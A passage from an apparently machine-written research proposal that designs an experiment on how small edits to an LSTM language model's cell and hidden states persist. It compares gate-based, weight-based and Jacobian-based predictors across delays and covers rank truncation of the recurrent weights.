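| High forget gate | Ten random mixtures of the 5 per cent of cells with the highest forget gates |

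All edits should have the same length, for example 1 per cent of the typical distance between two cell states in the text. Repeating the experiment at the full typical distance would show whether the results hold for edits large enough to steer the output. A run with units rescaled to equal variance would show whether the results depend on a few cells with unusually large values.

Finding the slow directions takes some care because a language model processing real text never settles at a fixed point. Let $P_k$ be the Jacobian from the cell state at one position to the whole state $k$ steps later, and let $A_k$ be the average of $P_k^T P_k$ over many positions. The average squared effect of a small edit $\delta$ is $\delta^T A_k\,\delta$, so edits along the leading eigenvectors of $A_{20}$ persist most strongly over 20 steps. The researcher should choose these directions on one text and test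 them on another. Because $A_{20}$ accounts for both the gates and the recurrent weights, the results for these directions set a ceiling for the simpler predictors.

The outcome needs two measures. The first is the distance between the edited and unedited states, divided by the length of the edit:

$$D_k = \frac{\|\tilde s_{t+k} - s_{t+k}\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

where $s$ contains both the cell state and the hidden state, and the tilde marks the edited run. The second is the divergence between the two runs' predictions for the next word:

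$$K_k = \sum_w p_k(w) \ln \frac{p_k(w)}{\tilde p_k(w)}$$

A change can remain in the state without affecting the output until a later word opens the right output gate, so both measures are needed. For small changes, $K_k$ grows with the square of the change, so its square root is the better match for $D_k$. Measuring at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps would cover both the immediate effect and any delayed growth. The calculation needs double precision because a forget gate of 0.9 leaves less than a billionth of a change after 200 steps, which single-precision rounding would hide.

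The three predictors can then each give a score to every edit:

$$\text{weights: } \|W_h \bar M \delta\|, \qquad \text{gates: } \Big(\sum_i \bar f_i^{\,2k}\,\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \text{Jacobian: } \big(\delta^T A_k\,\delta\big)^{1/2}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the geometric mean of unit $i$'s forget gate, which gives the correct decay when the gate varies over time. At each delay, one would check how well each score ranks the edits by their measured effect, and whether adding the weight score improves on the prediction from the gate score alone. The ranking is hard to predict because a strong recurrent direction can either preserve an edit or suppress it.

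Edits to the hidden state would need a separate analysis. These edits can enter the cells only through $W_h$, so those along top singular directions will, almost by construction, have a larger effect at the first step than those along bottom ones. The comparison is therefore informative only after that step. If the edits then fade at the same rate relative to their size on entry, the singular value determines how much of an edit enters the cells but not how long it lasts.

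The results should also be split by whether punctuation follows soon after the edit, because a full stop there could erase differences between directions. With 1,000 positions, 50 directions and 200 steps, the experiment requires 10 million steps of the network, or about ten or eleven passes through the Penn Treebank training text. By Salesforce Research's timings, training the AWD-LSTM for that many passes took roughly 12 minutes, though double precision would be slower.

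Comparing directions within one model cannot test the effect of rank, because rank is a single number for the whole matrix. Testing it would require truncating $W_h$ to several ranks, such as 400, 100 and 10, and repeating the edits at each rank before and after fine-tuning. Truncation also changes the gate values, so a control run should use the truncated weights in the candidate but replay the gates recorded from the original model. If persistence changes only when the gates are free to change, rank affects memory mainly through the gates. Training an LSTM with no recurrent weights, as Levy and colleagues did, would show how much persistence the gates can provide on their own.
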